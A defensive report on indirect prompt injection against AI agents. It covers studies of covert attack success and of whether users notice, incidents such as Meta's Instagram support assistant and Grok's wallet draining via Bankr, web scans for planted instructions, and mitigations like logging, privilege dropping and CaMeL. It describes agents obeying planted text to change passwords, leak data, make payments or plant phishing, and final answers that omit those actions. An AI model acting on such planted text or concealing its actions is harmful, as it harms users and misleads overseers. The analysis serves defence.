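INFUSE recorded what agents did but not how often their final answers revealed it. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, August 2026), which is by a different group from the medical-advice study, proposed measuring the two separately.

A success is covert if the agent carries out the attacker's task and its final answer gives no sign of it, and overt if the answer reveals what happened. The covert and overt success rates are each a share of all runs, including those in which the attack failed, so they add up to the ordinary attack success rate.

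The researchers tested four models on 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. GPT-4o then compared each final answer with the task and the goal, and labelled each successful attack as covert or overt. The researchers instructed it to choose covert if a remark could plausibly belong to the user's own task, which may have raised the covert count slightly. Its labels agreed well with those of human reviewers, though the reviewers did not check a sample from every defence.

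Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful runs of existing attacks with no defence in place. After carrying out the attacker's task, the agent either resumed work on the user's request or stopped and wrote its final answer. The researchers report the results as percentages of covert and overt runs, which readers can use to calculate the number of runs in each group.

| What the agent did after the attacker's task | Covert | Overt | Share covert |
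|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to the user's task | 675 | 317 | 68% |
| Went straight to its final answer | 322 | 773 | 29% |

Just under half of all successful attacks, 997 of 2,087, left no sign in the agent's answer. Agents that returned to the user's task usually reported only that task. According to the researchers, this is because an agent's final answer tends to describe the last thing it did. Suppose a user asks how much she spent in March, and an instruction planted in one of the transactions makes the agent change her password. If the agent then adds up the transactions, it will probably tell her only the total.

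This explanation can hold even if the agent isn't hiding anything. The total may be correct, and most users want a brief answer to a brief question. The pattern has many exceptions. About a third of the agents that returned to the user's task still mentioned the attacker's action, and more than a quarter of those that stopped right after the action did not mention it. Lee and colleagues also built an attack that exploits the pattern. On all four models, it produced more covert successes than any existing attack they tried.

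An attack that often succeeds may still be visible to the user. On a second test suite, an existing attack called ChatInject got Llama 3.3 70B to carry out the attacker's task in 250 of 544 runs, more than any other attack in that comparison, but the model's final answer disclosed the action in all 250.

A successful attack counts as covert if the answer doesn't mention the attacker's action, even if the answer is wrong or incomplete. Qwen3-235B completed the user's task in 90% of runs without an attack, but in only 55% under AgentDojo's standard attack. In some covert runs, the user would therefore have noticed a poor answer but had little reason to connect it with an attack.

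The four models are also old, with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 dating from 2024 and the other two from 2025. Nobody has published the same breakdown for any of the current leading models, so the share of roughly half may not apply to them. Models that follow far fewer planted instructions could still have the same reporting habit, since it concerns what an agent writes after it has complied.

### When fewer attacks succeed but more of them stay hidden

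Whether successful attacks are covert or overt affects how a company should judge a defence. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Qwen3-235B 37.62% of the time and did so covertly 29.72% of the time, so 79% of the successes were hidden.

The next test added Task Shield, which checks each tool call before it runs and blocks any that does not appear to serve the user's task. The attack success rate fell to 11.06%, with covert attacks accounting for 10.12 percentage points. The covert share of successful attacks rose to 91%.

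The check reduced covert successes from 282 runs to 96, a drop of about two-thirds, and overt successes from 75 to 9, a drop of 88%. Successful attacks fell by 71% overall, and nearly all the remaining ones were covert, the kind that users do not report. A company that learned of attacks only through user complaints might see the 88% drop and wrongly conclude that it had almost solved the problem.

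The shift did not occur with every model.

| Model, under the same attack | Successes without the check | Share covert | Successes with the check | Share covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 397 | 83% | 117 | 94% |
| Qwen3-235B | 357 | 79% | 105 | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 209 | 54% | 1 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 186 | 50% | 21 | 52% |

The hidden share barely changed for GPT-4o-mini, and the 100% for Llama comes from a single run. The hidden share also depended on the attack and the defence. When the researchers used ChatInject against Qwen3-235B, the check lowered the share from 48% to 19%, though only 21 attacks succeeded. Against the standard attack, a classifier that screened incoming text for injections lowered Qwen's hidden share from 79% to 60%.

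Defences therefore do not necessarily make the remaining attacks harder to see. To find out whether a particular defence has done so, a company should count covert and overt successes separately, before and after adding it, because a single success rate combines the two.

### Do people notice a manipulated agent?

Unlike a real user, the model that labelled these answers knew the attacker's goal and what to look for. Someone reading quickly may miss the attack even in an answer labelled overt. The studies of CV screening and compliance documents did not establish how many people would notice something wrong with a manipulated result.

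*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, February 2026) reports an experiment with 303 participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most had a university degree, about four in ten worked in IT or other technical jobs, and about half used language models every day.

Each participant completed three tasks with an AI agent, from a set of nine that included choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report, replying to email and planning a trip. The researchers planted an attack in every task. Five of the nine attacks used indirect prompt injection, such as hidden text in a CV, and the other four targeted the agent's memory or tools. Participants did not know the study was about security. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output.

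Everyone received some form of warning, and the researchers assigned the type at random.

| Warning | What the participant saw | Noticed something |
|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | A general warning before the tasks | 8.6% |
| Constant reminder | An icon and a short warning beside each answer | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | A box that stopped the work after a suspicious answer until the participant acknowledged it | 25.0% |

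Many more people noticed something than understood it. Only 2.7% correctly described the attack, apparently among those given the one-time notice. The rate seems to have been 17.2% among those given the interrupting alert.

People who answered "unsure" were counted as having noticed, so the table's figures are high estimates of how many people noticed. No participant used an agent that worked properly, so we can't tell how many would have reported something odd even when nothing was wrong. Every group also received a warning, and people who use an assistant that never mentions risks might notice even less.

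Li and colleagues write that the three groups had 101, 103 and 99 members, but their tables give 183, 60 and 60. If the tables are right, the two stronger warnings were each tested on too few people to show which works better. Li and colleagues also describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but another table lists 85 of the 303 people, or 28%, as having noticed an attack. Most likely, the lower rates are averages over tasks, and each person had three chances to notice something. Even if so, more than 70% of participants missed every attack they met.

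Technical knowledge did not appear to protect people. Among those who saw only the one-time notice, 6.8% of people with advanced technical expertise noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the rest. Li and colleagues call this an "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts check the quality of the work but trust the process behind it. The difference is small and the groups had only 69 and 114 members, so this is weak evidence that experts do worse, though it is stronger evidence that a company can't rely on its IT staff to spot what other employees miss.

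Knowing that a task was risky did little to help participants notice an attack. They rated the medical report task as the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed the attack in only 7.3% of cases. Many people who missed the attack said they trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, and some said the warnings made the system seem well protected.

The 25% result for the interrupting alert comes from people who had help that the victims of EchoLeak or the calendar attack would not have had. The alert appeared when the agent had produced a suspicious answer, and the researchers knew where the attacks were. A real product, like Gemini with its notices, can warn only of an attack it has detected, and it could then block the action instead of asking the user to judge it.

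The alert helped more when people could check the result themselves. With a cover letter, which they could reread, the rate rose from 6.3% under the one-time notice to 40% with the alert. With web search, it rose from 9.8% to 50%. It rose only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task, where the agent sent private information in an automatic reply and then deleted the message. A participant who checked the mailbox would not have found the reply.

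## The damage organisations should expect

When nobody notices an attack, the damage comes to light later, perhaps through a customer's complaint or a journalist's question. The table lists the kinds of damage an organisation would then face, with the best public evidence for each.

| Damage | Best public evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed personal data | Strangers got into Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant | Confirmed breach, though Meta blames ordinary code |
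| Disclosed trade secrets | The Copilot and Gemini leaks | Researchers' demonstrations |
| Stolen credentials | The token behind the unauthorised Cline release | Confirmed misuse, with injection the probable route |
| Money given away | An attacker emptied a cryptocurrency wallet tied to the chatbot Grok | Confirmed loss, mostly returned |
| Discounts given away | Tenable's booking agent cut the price of a trip to $0 | Researchers' demonstration |
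| Wrong decisions about people | Applicants and authors hid text in CVs and papers | Confirmed attempts, with effects shown only in the laboratory |
| Altered records | Models copied planted falsehoods into product records | Laboratory result |
| Harm passed on to customers | The Cline release put an unwanted agent on users' computers | Confirmed, with no serious harm reported |
| An investigation that cannot establish what happened | Meta does not know what the Instagram intruders read | Confirmed |

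### Accounts and personal data

The largest confirmed case involves an assistant that Meta introduced to help people locked out of their Facebook or Instagram accounts. Attackers asked it to send password-reset details for a stranger's Instagram account to their own email address. The assistant complied, which let them set a new password and log in. According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach affected 20,225 people. It began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May.

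The cause is disputed. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the assistant worked as intended, but a bug in separate code kept the system from properly checking whether the email address belonged to the account. Aiden Sinnott, a researcher at the security company Sophos, called the attack a form of prompt injection, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta*, a Ukrainian report based on one in The Guardian.

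Both descriptions can be right. The people making the requests had no authority over the accounts, and the assistant did what they asked, much as Tenable's booking agent did. But a working check in ordinary code would have stopped them however the assistant interpreted the request. The case is therefore good evidence of the damage an agent can do when no other part of the system enforces the rule, though it doesn't show much about how easily a language model is fooled.

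An intruder could read the account owner's private messages and see their date of birth, contact details and linked services. Meta wrote that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had accessed. It called its count of 37 people in Nebraska an upper bound because the owners themselves may have made some of the logins. The total of 20,225 is presumably also an upper bound, although Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports it as a minimum.

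The breach went on for 44 days before Meta discovered it. Some victims must have noticed sooner, because their passwords stopped working. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a 404 Media report that Telegram users had been discussing the method since March. Outside researchers published the method the same weekend that Meta says it found the problem. By then someone had apparently used it to post a picture from the Obama White House's account, inactive since 2017. The researchers believed that even accounts with two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) were vulnerable, but Meta says the intruders could log in only to accounts without it.

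Leaked trade secrets are different because nobody gets locked out. If the mail assistant in the purchasing example sends a price list to a rival, the company might notice only that it keeps losing bids by small margins, and it would attribute those losses to other causes.

After credentials are stolen, a company has to replace every password or token the attacker might have copied, then work out what the attacker did while they were valid. Cline was able to work this out partly because npm's public record showed every version. A company whose assistant leaked the password to a file store would have to check every file in it for changes, and might not be able to tell which files the attacker had read without changing.

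### Payments made by agents

In May 2026 an attacker took about $200,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet tied to Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to The Insider's Russian report *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте*, the wallet came from Bankr, a trading service that takes orders in plain language. Bankr creates a wallet for every account on the social network X that interacts with it, including Grok's.

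The attacker published an encoded message on X. Grok decoded it in a public reply, and the decoded text was an order to Bankr to transfer three billion tokens. Bankr treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and made the transfer. Grok did little more than decode the message, so the failure was mainly in Bankr, which treated anything Grok's account posted as the owner's wishes.

Bankr's developer said that 80% of the money had been returned, which would leave a loss of about $40,000. The developer added that the attacker might be allowed to keep the rest as an informal reward for finding the flaw. To prevent this kind of attack, an earlier version of Bankr had refused to act on Grok's replies, but its developers had not carried the rule over into the latest version. They restored it after the theft.

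Another loss at Bankr, on 19 May, is much weaker evidence. The company confirmed that an attacker accessed 14 wallets and promised to repay everyone. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) puts the loss at $170,000 or more, while Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that three wallets linked to the attacker held $440,000. Both articles rely on Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist, for the explanation that the attacker again exploited the link between Grok and Bankr.

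The loss is confirmed, but prompt injection has not been confirmed as the cause. Yu's post quoted a reply from Bankr's own bot, and a bot's account of its own failure is unreliable evidence of the cause. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account. Bankr told the victims to set up new wallets on a clean device and look for malware. That advice fits stolen private keys at least as well as it fits prompt injection.

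Other attackers target any agent that can make payments. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security company Zscaler found web pages with hidden payment instructions for AI agents. One page offered a code library and included instructions for agents to pay a licence fee of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars. Zscaler suspects that the attacker kept the sum small to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

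In Zscaler's own test, 4 of 26 models paid. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount on the page, so there is no evidence that the page tricked a real agent into paying. If such a page did work, the loss would be hard to notice. Ten thousand agents paying $3 each would bring in $30,000, but each owner would see only a $3 charge that looked like any other software fee.

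Spending limits help only if the agent cannot change them. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed user-set policies and lifted spending caps. The test was run in a laboratory and does not show real losses, but a company that relies on a cap should find out whether its bank or its agent enforces it.

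### Wrong decisions and harm to customers

If an employer discovered that hidden text had raised some candidates' scores, it could correct the scores quickly. Undoing its hiring decisions would be much harder, because it would already have hired someone and the candidates it rejected might have taken other jobs. A scientific conference would have the same difficulty after publishing its list of accepted papers. Nobody has documented such a case, although the study of hireEZ's CVs shows that applicants try to raise their scores with hidden text.

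Deceiving an AI reviewer can also expose other people to fraud. In December 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described a page that advertised "military" glasses with a false discount and invented comments. The page also contained hidden instructions, repeated in 24 different forms, telling AI ad checkers to approve it. If an advertising company had let the page through, buyers would have lost money. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this technique has worked on an ad checker in actual use.

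Prompt injection could let an attacker exploit customers' trust in an organisation. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a demonstration at Bunq, a Dutch online bank with more than 20 million customers. Vissers and Van hamme sent a customer two cents with planted text in the payment's description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and presented a personalised phishing message. Customers who distrust strange emails might still trust this message because it appeared inside the bank's own app, in answer to their own question.

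The two researchers work for a company that sells protection for agents, and they describe a proof of concept, not an attack on real customers. After a real attack, a customer who lost money would say that the bank's assistant had told them what to do, and the bank's records would show a genuine transfer of two cents and then a payment the customer had approved. Whether the bank or the customer should bear the loss is a legal question of the kind that Moffatt's claim against Air Canada only partly answered.

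### How much planted text is on the public web

Scans of the web measure attempts at prompt injection rather than confirmed losses. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. With pages added from two services that scan computers connected to the internet, they found 31,206 matches, many in tutorials and news reports about prompt injection. After grouping similar matches and reviewing them by hand, they confirmed 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

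Planted text is rare on the web as a whole. In the Common Crawl part of the collection, about one page in 124,000 contained a confirmed instruction. The two scanning services returned only pages that already matched the phrases, so their results can't be used to estimate a rate.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Share of all 15,387 |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 57.8% |
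| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20.1% |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Extract data | 13 | 0.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one instruction can have several aims. It is also hard to state a single share with harmful intent. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, which would make well over half of the instructions offensive. But 8,469 of the 8,894 disruptive instructions merely ask for rubbish such as random numbers, and many site owners may have added them to annoy companies that copy their pages. Far fewer of the instructions could cause the kinds of damage listed above. The disruptive group includes 157 instructions to run commands, such as deleting a database, and the promotional group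 includes 48 that recommend a job candidate. Of the 13 attempts to extract data, nine asked only for the model's own instructions.

Most of this text would also have failed. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the injected instructions most often, at most 8% of the time. Compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the software preserved the page's structure, which helps a model distinguish a heading or a hidden comment from the article.

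In April 2026, Google published a similar scan of several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. It searched for well-known prompt injection phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each passage belonged to the surrounding article, and had people check the results. Google found pranks, requests to AI systems that summarise pages, search promotion and attempts to keep agents away. It found only a few attempts to steal data, and these were unsophisticated.

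Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so outsiders cannot tell whether this means a handful of new pages or thousands. Three months is also a short period for projecting a trend, and a single website with many pages can greatly change such a figure. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, one site held 2,180 instructions.

Unit 42's March 2026 analysis of detections from its own monitoring data is more alarming. Nonsense output was again the most frequent aim, at 28.6%, but data destruction accounted for 14.2%, getting past content checks for 9.5%, promoting malicious sites in search results for 8.1% and unauthorised payments for 6.2%. Unit 42 rates these last four aims, which together make up 38%, as high or critical in severity.

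One page contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, another to make a donation and a third to buy running shoes. Unit 42 has little information on which instructions succeed, so the ratings reflect what each was meant to achieve. A security company's monitoring is likely to find more suspicious sites than a scan of a general archive, which may explain much of the difference from the other two scans. Unit 42 published no total either, and its employer sells protection against these attacks.

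The scans of Common Crawl miss the attacks that should worry a company most. They search for known phrases, but EchoLeak's email read like ordinary business mail, and the friend's request that redirected a refund contained nothing a phrase list would catch. They also cover only public pages, which leaves out private email, calendar invitations and CVs, and they include very few posts from social networks such as the one used to send the order to Bankr. The Cline attacker changed the planted title after about five minutes, so a monthly snapshot would almost certainly have missed it.

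### When the 72 hours start

A leak of personal data creates legal duties even if it triggered no alert. Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation responsible for the data must notify its data protection authority of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. Unauthorised changes to personal data also count as breaches, so an agent that rewrites customers' addresses can trigger the same duty. A leaked price list with no personal data does not trigger the GDPR duty, though a contract with the supplier may require notice.

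The 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, not when the data leaks. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, considers an organisation aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. Its Guidelines 9/2022 allow a short investigation after a tip or a suspicious event to establish whether a breach took place, and the 72 hours do not run during that investigation.

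Suppose a personnel officer's AI assistant follows planted instructions on Monday 2 March and emails a staff list to a stranger. Nobody notices, so the period for reporting the breach does not begin. At 10 a.m. on Thursday 16 April, a journalist asks the company whether it has lost staff data but offers no proof. The company searches its records and finds the email at 3 p.m. on Friday. It then has until 3 p.m. on Monday to report the breach. If the journalist had attached part of the list, the company would probably have counted as aware of the breach on Thursday, as soon as somebody recognised the list.

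The company would not break the 72-hour rule by failing to notice the leak for six weeks. But the GDPR also requires appropriate security, and the Board expects organisations to have measures for detecting breaches. An authority could therefore penalise the company for having no way to detect the leak, or for postponing its investigation to delay the deadline.

When a supplier runs the assistant, the evidence may be on the supplier's servers, as in ShadowLeak. A supplier that processes data on a customer's behalf has to report a breach to that customer without undue delay, and the customer normally counts as aware of the breach once it receives the report. When Aim Labs published the EchoLeak vulnerability, companies learned that a leak had been possible. They then had a reason to ask Microsoft questions, but they did not yet count as aware of a breach of their own.

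### What to report when the logs are incomplete

The notification has to describe the breach, its likely consequences and the organisation's response, and name a contact for the authority. The organisation may give approximate numbers of people and records, and may send information in stages when it does not have everything at once, so incomplete logs do not justify a delay.

In the example, the log might show that the assistant sent one attachment but not which file it was. The company could report every staff list the officer could open, give the largest number of people who might be affected, and say that it does not know which list was sent. If the breach is likely to put those people at high risk, Article 34 also requires the company to tell them. The company must keep an internal record of every personal data breach, including those it did not have to report.

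Meta's letter to Nebraska follows this pattern, although it is a notice to a US state and not a GDPR notification. Meta listed everything the intruders could have reached, gave an upper bound for the number of people and admitted that it did not know what the intruders had accessed. The letter is dated 5 June, five days after the discovery. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline, if it had applied, would have been 3 June. Meta would have had to file separately in Europe, so the letter's date does not show that it was late there.

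Not knowing which accounts were misused adds to the damage. Meta had to put every potentially affected account through a security check and tell all the owners to reset their passwords, including those whose accounts nobody had misused. With a reliable record of who had opened what, it could have reassured some owners and given others a specific warning.

### What insurance might cover

Insurers have started to add exclusions for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, prepared optional clauses that exclude certain generative AI claims from general liability policies, for use from January 2026. Those policies mainly cover injury, damaged property and some claims over advertising or publications. A silent leak is more likely to fall under a cyber policy, and a fraudulent payment under a cyber or crime policy.

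Some common insurance terms fit silent failures badly. A policy may cover "unauthorised access", but the insurer could argue that none occurred if an agent used its own valid permissions. A crime policy may exclude money that the insured handed over voluntarily, so the insurer could dispute a claim for a payment the agent was allowed to make. A claim also needs a date and an amount, and the company may be unable to prove either. It makes sense to ask the insurer before signing whether the policy would cover the example of the purchasing assistant and its price list, and to get the answer in writing.

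### Are attacks rare, or do silent ones go uncounted?

Few organisations have confirmed a loss from prompt injection. This may be because attackers rarely try or succeed, or because nobody counts the attacks that leave no trace.

A good deal of evidence supports the first reading. The scans found hardly any text aimed at theft, and current leading models ignore most text of the kind the scans did find. Microsoft reported that it knew of no customer harmed by EchoLeak. Google suggests the reason is economic, since attackers used to see prompt injection as exotic and difficult, and the systems they fooled often could not carry out a harmful action reliably. Ordinary phishing still works, so many criminals have little need for anything new. Google expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

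The way the confirmed cases came to light supports the second reading. The order to Bankr was a public post, the Cline release appeared in npm's public record, and hijackers published a picture from a famous Instagram account. A leak like EchoLeak would have left no comparable public evidence. In Lee and colleagues' tests, about half of the successful attacks left no sign in the agent's answer, so even attentive users would have reported only some of them.

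But showing that an attack can stay hidden does not show that it happens often. The idea that silent attacks go uncounted is also hard to refute, because it can explain any shortage of cases.

The small number of known cases is fairly good evidence that agents rarely make large fraudulent payments. Companies reconcile their accounts and people notice when their savings disappear, so more cases would have surfaced by now if such payments were common. The small number is much weaker evidence about charges of a few dollars, and weakest about copied data and undeserved scores, which no routine check would reveal. An organisation can reasonably plan for few large thefts, but it has no sound basis for estimating the number of unnoticed leaks.

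Surveys by security companies will not provide that number, because managers can report only the incidents somebody noticed and may count anything from a rude chatbot to a stolen database as an AI incident. The company that publishes the survey also usually sells a remedy. Official statistics can hide the role of AI. Maine's register files Meta's breach under "Other", so a researcher who counted breaches by category would not see that an AI assistant was involved.

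Looking for leaks before anyone complains would produce better data. Suppliers could rescan stored mail and tool logs with newer detectors, and publish how many planted instructions reached an assistant and how many it followed. Microsoft could do this for EchoLeak's route through Teams, if it still has the records. Independent auditors could check every outgoing message in a random sample of agent sessions against what the user asked for. Breach registers could record whether an AI agent was involved and how the organisation found out.

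Decoys would test for theft directly. A company could place an invented password or customer record where only its assistant would normally read it, and watch for anyone trying to use it. If 1,000 companies did this for a year and nobody tried to use a decoy, the yearly rate of detectable leaks of this kind would probably be below 0.3% per company. The true rate of theft could be higher, because the test would miss thieves who copied a decoy without using it. But if attackers used ten of the decoys and none of those ten companies had noticed a leak, that would be strong evidence against the view that few leaks are reported because few happen.

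## What the cases share, and which records and limits would have helped

The table compares nine cases to help organisations see where silent failures leave traces. The Cline, Instagram and Grok cases caused confirmed harm. The hidden text in CVs and papers and the Alibaba Cloud message were real attempts with no proven effect. The other four cases were researchers' tests.

| Case | Who wrote the text | Valid permission used | What people saw | Where the evidence was | Who found it | Ordinary defect also needed? |
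|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Anyone who could email the employee | Reading her mail and files | An answer to her question | The email, and traffic through Microsoft's Teams service | Aim Labs | Yes: link filter, list of permitted sites |
| Gemini calendar leak | Sender of an invitation | Reading private events, creating new ones | A reply that she was free | The new event's description | Miggo | None reported |
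| ShadowLeak | Sender of an email | Reading mail, opening web addresses | No sign of the request | The email, and OpenAI's servers if it kept records | Radware | None reported |
| Travel-booking agent | A customer | Reading and editing any booking | An ordinary booking | The conversation and the booking file | Tenable | Yes: no check on whose booking it was |
| CVs and papers | Applicants and authors | Scoring or reviewing | An ordinary score or review | Hidden text in the file | Researchers and journalists | No |
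| Cline release | Unknown GitHub user | Running commands | A tool that worked as before | Archived issue title, npm's public record | Khan (the weakness), a security company (the release) | Yes: shared cache, tokens that did too much |
| Alibaba Cloud message | The supplier | None, as far as anyone knows | Failed calls | The service's raw replies | The developer | No |
| Instagram accounts | Hijackers | Sending password-reset details | A password that stopped working | Login records | Meta, and outside researchers the same weekend | Yes, according to Meta |
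| Grok's wallet | An attacker on X | Transferring tokens | A public reply | Public posts | Not reported | Yes: Bankr had dropped a rule against obeying Grok |

All the permissions had an ordinary purpose, so the company would have lost something useful by removing them. The evidence usually survived, but it was often in two places that nobody had reason to compare, as in ShadowLeak.

Outsiders discovered most of the problems. This is partly because security companies publish what they find, while a business that catches an attack may not. Still, Meta is the only operator in the table known to have found the problem itself, and that took 44 days.

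Five of the nine cases, including all three with confirmed harm, also required an ordinary defect. Three cases is a small sample, but it suggests starting with the faults that engineers already know how to repair, such as missing ownership checks and tokens with too many permissions. These repairs don't make the model harder to fool, which is one reason Microsoft has had to keep patching Copilot.

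### Linking each action to what the model had read

David C advises operators to work out how an attacker might corrupt their system, what the attacker would want, and what normal use looks like. He says they should then log enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. He also recommends watching for failed calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack. CSC's *artificial intelligence prompt injection*, a page of advice on an Isle of Man government site, also recommends tracking prompts and tool calls, with alerts for patterns such as repeated attempts to override instructions.

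Failures reveal some attacks. Cline's nightly jobs failed for several days before the unauthorised release, and OpenAI's agent refused some of Radware's early attempts. But an attacker can test an attack elsewhere first, so the victim's log may contain only the version that works. Khan tested his method on a copy of Cline's project, and anyone can open their own account with a commercial assistant. In the purchasing example, every tool call that led to the leak of the price list returned "success".

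To expose that leak, the log would have to connect the sending of the list with the text that prompted it. A useful entry would contain:

- the employee's request in her own words
- every item in the prompt when the model made the call, with its author
- the whole call, including the recipient and the attached file
- any approval, and what the approver saw

An investigator could then search for messages sent to unfamiliar addresses after the model had read an outsider's text, in sessions where the user had not asked to send anything. That search would find the price list and leave out most legitimate messages.

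Such a log shows what the model had read but doesn't prove what caused the action. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues recommend showing which data supports an agent's output in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), but acknowledge that this is difficult to do robustly. An investigator could get better evidence by repeating the session several times in a test system, with and without the suspicious email. If the assistant sends the file only when the email is present, the email is almost certainly the cause. This test is possible only if the company kept the full input.

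The log becomes a second copy of everyone's mail, and the company has to protect it as carefully as the original. Searching the log for unusual calls also works poorly for a CV screener, because the screener doesn't make any. The log would contain the hidden text, but somebody would have to look for it.

### Dropping to the author's privileges

A log helps after an injection has done damage. To limit the damage beforehand, David C recommends Willison and Bista's rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. A stranger who emails a company has no right to use its privileged tools, so a model reading that email should not have access to them either.

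In the purchasing example, the stranger may write to the employee but may not search her files or send mail in her name. After opening his message, the assistant could still write her a summary but could not fetch or send the price list. EchoLeak is harder to prevent this way because the private text and the stranger's email entered the prompt together, and taking tools away afterwards would leave the private text there. Copilot would have had to keep the two apart from the start, or produce an answer that could not trigger a request to an outside server.

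In the calendar case, the rule would let Gemini read an invitation and answer the user, but not copy private meetings into an event the inviter can open. Applied strictly, it would also stop Gemini from booking a lunch for anyone whose calendar contains an outsider's invitation, which is nearly everyone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a milder limit for booking assistants, hiding event descriptions from an agent that only needs free time slots. Miggo planted its text in a description, so this limit would have hidden it from Gemini, but an attacker could still try planting text in the title.

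The rule suits the issue tracker best. Any GitHub user can open an issue and comment on it, but can't run programs in Cline's build system. An agent with only those privileges could still have sorted issues and replied to them, but it could not have installed the attacker's package.

The Cline case also shows why counting an agent's powers isn't enough. A diagram on Willison's blog shows three: reading untrustworthy input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. It labels any overlap of two "lower risk". Cline's agent seems to belong in one of those overlaps, because it read strangers' text and could run commands but had no access to the release tokens. The agent reached the tokens indirectly, through the cache it shared with the nightly job.

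The rule's main weakness appears with mail and calendars. An assistant that reads fourteen messages from fourteen people would keep only the privileges that all of them share, and could not do much of what its user wants. For example, the user may reasonably ask it to find an address in a stranger's email and write to that address, which requires both the untrusted text and the ability to send mail.

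### How CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tries to allow such requests safely. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison for two language models, one with access to tools and another that reads untrusted text. In Willison (2025), *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the example is a user who asks her assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles it as follows:

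1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that will fetch the email, extract an address and send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so planted text can make it return the wrong address but cannot make it send anything.
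4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from the email, so it carries the email's tag as untrusted.
5. Before the reminder goes out, a policy (a small piece of code) checks the tags. If the address is one the user already trusts, the interpreter sends the message. Otherwise it can refuse or ask her.

Willison's original design lacked the last two steps. As he acknowledges, an attacker could have replaced Bob's address with their own, and the planning model would have sent the reminder there even though the planted text never reached it. CaMeL calls its tags capabilities, like the objects Hardy preferred for files, and uses them for a similar purpose, which is to keep the right to use something attached to the thing itself.

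In the purchasing example, the plan for "summarise my unread mail" contains no step for searching files or sending messages, so the stranger's text could distort the summary but not leak the price list. In the calendar case, the plan would contain no step for creating an event. If the user had asked for a lunch booking, a policy could still stop Gemini from putting details of a private meeting into an event that colleagues can read.

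### The cost in completed tasks

The CaMeL paper claims to have effectively solved AgentDojo. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections counted as successful in CaMeL's tests, but that neither is a plain failure of the design. One changed a document that the user had told the agent to follow when making a payment, and CaMeL does not try to prevent this kind of attack. The other was a hotel review that the agent quoted, and AgentDojo's automatic check mistook the quotation for a successful attack.

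Other researchers have since run CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence of the same name, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. SecureClaw completed 59 of the same tasks. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL's published software to run the comparison.

Garby and colleagues separated the effect of CaMeL's policies on task completion from the effect of planning in advance. They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times with each of two models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. CaMeL completed 66 of 96 runs (69%) with the policies off and 36 (37.5%) with them on. Among the attacked runs that finished, no attacks succeeded in 588 runs with the policies on, and five succeeded in 622 runs with them off. Many attacked runs never finished, and 16 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.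 Garby and colleagues were also comparing CaMeL with their own system.

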